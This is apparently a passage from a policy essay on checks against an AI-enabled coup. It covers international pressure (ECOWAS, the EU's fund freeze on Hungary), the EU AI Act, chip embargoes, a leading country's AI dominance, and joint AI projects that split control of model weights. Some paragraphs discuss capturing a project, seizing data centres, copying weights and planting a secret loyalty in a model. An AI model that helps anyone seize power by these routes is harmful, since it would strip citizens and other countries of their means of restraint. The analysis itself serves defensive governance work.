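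To protect against central capture, states need the power to enforce AI rules and see incident reports more than they need the power to write different rules. Congress could set one standard, with one form and one deadline, and still let states sue companies that break it. It did this in the 1998 law on children's online privacy, which state attorneys general can enforce in federal court. Companies could also send each incident report to several state attorneys general at little extra cost. Each additional recipient would give hackers another chance to steal the reports, so it might be wise to start with a few states that can keep them secure, including some led by each party.

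## International bodies and other countries as checks

A president can sue a state, cut its grants or have its attorney general prosecuted. He has much less power over a foreign government or the staff of an international body, because his courts mostly can't reach them and he doesn't control their salaries. Outsiders can restrain a national leader by making law that binds the government, withholding its money, sharing control of something it needs, or resisting it directly and sheltering its opponents.

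Direct resistance worked in Gambia. President Yahya Jammeh lost an election in December 2016, conceded, and then refused to leave. The winner, Adama Barrow, took the oath of office in January at Gambia's embassy in Senegal. Troops from ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, crossed the border the same day. Gambia's army chief said he wouldn't make his men fight them, and Jammeh went into exile two days later.

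But Gambia is tiny and Senegal almost surrounds it. ECOWAS threatened force again in 2023, when soldiers overthrew the president of Niger, a much larger country. Neighboring military governments promised to defend the new rulers, and ECOWAS backed down.

### The European Union and Hungary

The European Union (EU) has no army, but it has more legal and financial power over its members than any other international body. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary tested that power for 16 years. Orbán won enough seats in 2010 to amend the constitution. He then took control of the courts, took control of much of the media, and changed the election rules in his party's favour, according to The Europe Center's *Hungary’s 2026 Election Signals Democratic Shift*. His government said the EU was punishing Hungary for its policies on immigration and LGBTQ+ issues.

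EU law bound Hungary, but it was enforced slowly. In 2012 Hungary abruptly lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out several hundred of them. In November of that year the EU's top court ruled against the change, but the government had already filled many of the posts. In 2020 the court struck down a law aimed at Central European University, which had moved its teaching to Vienna the year before.

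Article 7 of the EU treaty allows a harsher penalty, suspending a country's vote, but only if all the other members agree that that country is seriously breaching the EU's values. The EU has started this procedure only twice, against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, and neither case reached sanctions, according to LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026). For years Poland and Hungary each promised to protect the other.

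The EU could withhold money more easily. Under a regulation adopted in 2020, a large majority of member governments can suspend payments, and no single country can veto the suspension. Governments first used the regulation in 2022, when *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2506* suspended 55% of the funding for three programmes in Hungary, or €6.3 billion according to Agence Europe. The EU also withheld money under two other sets of rules, and European Law Blog's *Who Bears the Costs of Systemic Rule of Law Breaches?* puts the total at over €30 billion. Spread over the EU's seven-year budget, that is roughly 2% of Hungary's output each year.

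Withholding EU money also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Orbán's government had handed many public universities to trusts and put its own politicians on the trusts' boards, so the EU barred 21 universities from new research and student-exchange grants. This affected about 60% of Hungary's students and university staff. Six universities sued and lost. The court held that the EU could withhold the money without showing that the universities had misused any.

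Orbán also had a veto to bargain with. Many EU decisions on foreign policy need unanimity, and he used this to hold up aid to Ukraine and sanctions on Russia. Newsday (2026) reports that in December 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, released €10.2 billion to Hungary, saying the country had carried out enough reforms. Shortly afterwards Orbán stopped blocking membership talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament suspects a connection, according to *EU Advocate General* (2026) by Daniel Freund, a member who helped start the Parliament's lawsuit over the payment.

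In February 2026 an adviser to the EU's top court recommended annulling the 2023 release of EU funds to Hungary. She said the Commission may not pay until the required reforms are in force and working (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24*, 2026). The opinion came two months before a Hungarian election, and The European Conservative's *EU Court Says Hungary Funds Were Unlawfully Released in 2023* presented it as more political pressure on Orbán.

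The EU probably helped Orbán more than it hindered him for most of his time in office. The political scientist Daniel Kelemen calls this an "authoritarian equilibrium" and gives three reasons for it. The first is that Orbán's party, Fidesz, had allies in Europe who protected him. Until 2021 Fidesz belonged to the European People's Party (EPP), an alliance of centre-right parties. The German chancellor Angela Merkel, whose party was the largest in the alliance, worked to block serious sanctions, according to *How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy* (Kelemen 2026).

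The second is money. Hungary received more EU funding per person than any other member, and Kelemen says Orbán used it to enrich his circle and reward supporters. The third is emigration. Dissatisfied Hungarians could move freely to Vienna or Berlin, which was good for them but left fewer opposition voters in Hungary.

Like José Murat in Oaxaca, Orbán relied largely on money from the level of government above his own, and politicians there protected him because he was useful to them.

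That protection had weakened by the end of 2022. Fidesz had left the EPP as other members prepared to expel it, and Merkel had retired. Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar, whose Tisza party won 55.3% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a campaign group's report on the election. Kelemen thinks EU pressure was crucial. He argues that the freeze contributed to an economic slowdown and began to break up Orbán's network of supporters, and that voters who had tolerated corruption while living standards were rising no longer did.

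Others emphasise what happened inside Hungary. *Orbán’s Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story* (Demeny and Krekó, 2026) reports that the share of Hungarians who perceived a threat of war fell from 46% to 29% in a year, which weakened Orbán's main campaign message. Magyar also warned supporters about smears before they appeared, united most opposition voters and visited more than 700 towns and villages. Inflation had passed 25% in early 2023, partly because of energy prices. No one can say how many votes the freeze changed. Its clearest contribution was to let Magyar promise voters that the money would return if they changed the government.

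In May 2026 the European Commission agreed to release €16.4 billion if Hungary met 27 major conditions and more than 100 smaller ones, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*. In October the EU's member governments lifted the anti-corruption funding curbs imposed in 2022 and freed €4.2 billion, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026). The other €2.1 billion frozen under the curbs had expired because Hungary missed the reform deadlines.

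The Article 7 case was still open in late November. The EPP wants to close it, while parties to its left think this is too early, according to tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac*. Tisza now belongs to the EPP and has the same power to rewrite the constitution that Orbán had in 2010. Magyar has used his majority to restore judicial independence and join the EU's anti-corruption prosecutor, though a Fidesz politician accuses his government of political trials. If he started to abuse that power, the EPP might again be slow to act, as it was when it protected Orbán.

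The EU's main way to put pressure on a member government is to withhold funds. This worked on Hungary because Hungary needed the money. It would be much weaker against Germany, which pays more into the EU than it receives, and it might have little effect on a government funded by taxes on AI companies. No international body funds the United States, so none could put this kind of pressure on it.

### What the EU and the US–China talks can do about AI

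The EU also regulates AI through its AI Act of 2024, under which the Commission's AI Office supervises companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to fix a model or take it off the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, including deaths, damage and breaches of fundamental rights. An American developer may therefore have to report a problem to European officials, whom no US president can dismiss, even if the state laws in California, New York and Illinois don't cover it.

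But the Act doesn't cover military or national security uses, where a coup would be most likely to start. Taking a model off the European market also wouldn't stop the US government from using it.

The EU's AI Act bans some tools an autocrat might want, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and limits live facial recognition by police. National authorities enforce most of these rules against their own governments, so a leader who controlled the authority might ignore the rules until the European Commission took the country to court. The Council of the EU (2026) approved an amendment that postponed stricter duties for AI in policing, border control and courts until December 2027.

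The United States and China have much less in place between them. In September 2026, after a summit between their presidents, they agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on advanced AI. The announced terms don't let either country inspect, fine or stop the other's AI projects. The channel might prevent an accident from turning into a war, but it gives neither government a way to restrain how the other uses AI at home.

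### The chip supply chain

No country can yet make the most advanced AI chips alone. American companies such as Nvidia design most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML for the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon, and ASML relies on Zeiss in Germany for the machines' mirrors. Japan supplies many of the chemicals, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends keeping essential parts of this chain, as well as data centres, spread across democratic countries to prevent an extreme concentration of power.

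Governments have already used the chip supply chain to put pressure on another country. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the Netherlands and Japan followed with their own controls the next year. In principle, the Netherlands and Japan could also refuse to supply the US government if a president seized authoritarian control of it.

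A chip embargo would take effect slowly, because chips already installed would keep working for years. If the captured country had four times as much computing power as its rivals and added none, rivals who doubled theirs every seven months would need 14 months to catch up. An embargo would therefore be useless against a sudden coup, but it might hinder a leader who needed several years to automate an army.

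Countries that supply the United States with chips and chipmaking equipment would be reluctant to start an embargo. Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and would hope for its help if China invaded. TSMC would lose its largest customers and ASML some of its sales, so each country would prefer another to act first. The United States also has leverage over these suppliers, because most chip factories use American software and equipment. TSMC's expansion in Arizona makes chip production less vulnerable to a war over Taiwan, but it also reduces what other countries could withhold from a US president.

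An embargo also requires foreign governments to agree that a capture has happened. European Union governments froze funds for Hungary in 2022, 12 years after Viktor Orbán returned to power. Hungary has fewer than ten million people, and agreement could be harder to reach about a larger country.

### If the captured country leads in AI

All these checks work only if other countries stay strong enough to use them. Forethought warns that if AI development becomes very rapid, the leading country could gain extreme dominance over the others, and whoever staged a coup there could effectively take control of the rest of the world. Forethought has the United States in mind at present, and possibly China later.

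How likely this is depends on the size of the lead and how much AI speeds up other research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. A four-month lead, about the gap between the best closed and open-weight models in 2026, would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace if research ran ten times faster than usual, and 33 years if it ran a hundred times faster.

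A three-year technological lead may not be enough for one country to dominate the world. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not gain control of the Soviet Union, though it had few bombs at first. Better weapons also require building factories and running physical tests, which AI can't speed up as easily as mathematics or programming. But a 33-year lead could let a country find other countries' missile submarines or break into the computers that control their weapons.

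Nuclear weapons might still deter a foreign dictator from attacking countries that have them, such as France, but those countries could be unable to help the people he already ruled.

Other countries would have the most influence while the leader was still consolidating power at home and the country's lead in AI was small. But the evidence of a takeover would be least clear then, and many of those countries would be running their own offices on the leading country's models. In 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models, so foreign users already know how quickly they could lose access.

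### Building AI jointly

Countries could build the most advanced AI together to keep any one of them from getting far ahead. Some proposals take CERN, the European physics laboratory, as their model. Its member states contribute according to their national income but have one vote each on its council. The United States would be hard to persuade to accept an equal vote, since it would probably provide most of the chips and researchers.

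The philosopher William MacAskill is among those who have suggested Intelsat, an international organisation set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, as a model for governing AI. The American member began with about 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held, or about 73.5%. The United States could therefore block such decisions but couldn't make them without the support of some of its partners.

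A joint AI project would also have to divide control of its buildings and of the model's weights (its trained parameters). The table shows one possible design.

| | How members could divide control | What a captured member could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Shares reflect contributions, but nobody can approve training or a new use alone | Block decisions, as Orbán did in the EU |
| Sites | Several countries host data centres, and none has most of the chips | Seize the centres on its own territory |
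| Model weights | The project encrypts the weights and splits the key among five countries, so that any three can unlock them | Copy the weights from a machine that is running them |
| Security | Guards and inspectors from several members work at every site | Expel the foreigners, which would at least warn the others |

Splitting the key would make misuse much less likely if each country's risk of capture were independent of the others'. If each of the five countries had a 10% chance of capture, the chance that at least three would be captured, enough to unlock the model, would be about 0.9%, compared with 10% if one country held the whole key. Requiring all five pieces would make misuse even rarer, but there would be a 41% chance that at least one government would be captured and could lock everyone else out by withholding its piece.

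The key protects only stored weights, however. A computer has to unlock them to run the model, and soldiers could seize the data centre while it is running. The project could split the running model too, with half its layers in one country and half in another. If the sites were 6,000 km apart, a signal would take about 60 milliseconds to go there and back. The model would need one round trip for each piece of a word, which would limit one conversation to roughly 12 words a second, a usable speed. Training a model this way would be much harder, because the sites would have to exchange far more data.

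The strongest objection to an international body is that it might have no rivals. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body allowed to build the most advanced AI, while its members banned such work everywhere else. This could slow a dangerous race. But anyone who captured the consortium, or planted a secret loyalty in its model, would face no comparable AI elsewhere, and outsiders would have no equally capable system to look for the loyalty. Forethought thinks a single project makes the risk of a coup significantly higher, and advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

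A joint project that left national and private projects running would avoid most of this danger, though it would do less to slow the race. If members could leave with a working copy of the model, they would have some protection against a captured project, but a captured member could also leave with a copy.

### Nowhere outside

The worry about a single authority long predates AI. Immanuel Kant argued in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that separate states, even if constantly at risk of war, were better than one power that had absorbed them all. He thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a voluntary league of free states that would prevent war without ruling its members.

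Kant expected a despotic world government to fall apart, but the economist Bryan Caplan is less optimistic. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he argues that totalitarian governments have been vulnerable partly because freer and richer countries existed beside them. Those countries competed with them militarily, and their example made citizens and even officials doubt the system. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours, and better surveillance could help it last.

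Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He raised this to 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and lowered it to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall. He makes clear that these are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much importance he gives to having countries outside a totalitarian government's control.

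AI makes Kant's comfort weaker too, because loyal AI systems could apply the same order in every city on the same day.

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people need protection from both anarchy, in which nobody restrains states, and hierarchy, in which one ruler restrains everyone. He calls an arrangement that guards against both a "negarchy". His main example is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War, when the states gave up separate foreign policies but kept their own militias, and the union had only a small army. He thinks nuclear weapons give all countries a reason to bind themselves in a similar way, mainly through arms control rather than a world government. Such an arrangement can fail, however, as the American union did when its members went to war with each other.

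Supporters of international AI rules can reply that a body with one narrow task is very different from a world state. The EU employs about 60,000 people and spends roughly 1% of its members' income. It could freeze Hungary's grants but could not have occupied Budapest, and Britain left peacefully in 2020. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites around the world but has no nuclear weapons.

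A narrow treaty could probably limit the power of an international inspectorate, but it would do less to limit a body that holds the most capable AI. A model that can design weapons, plan campaigns and break into networks would give its owner broad power whatever the treaty said. It would therefore be safer for an international body to inspect data centres and publish what it finds, while several countries keep the models. Such a body would depend on governments to let its inspectors in. North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors in December 2002 and tested its first nuclear weapon less than four years later.
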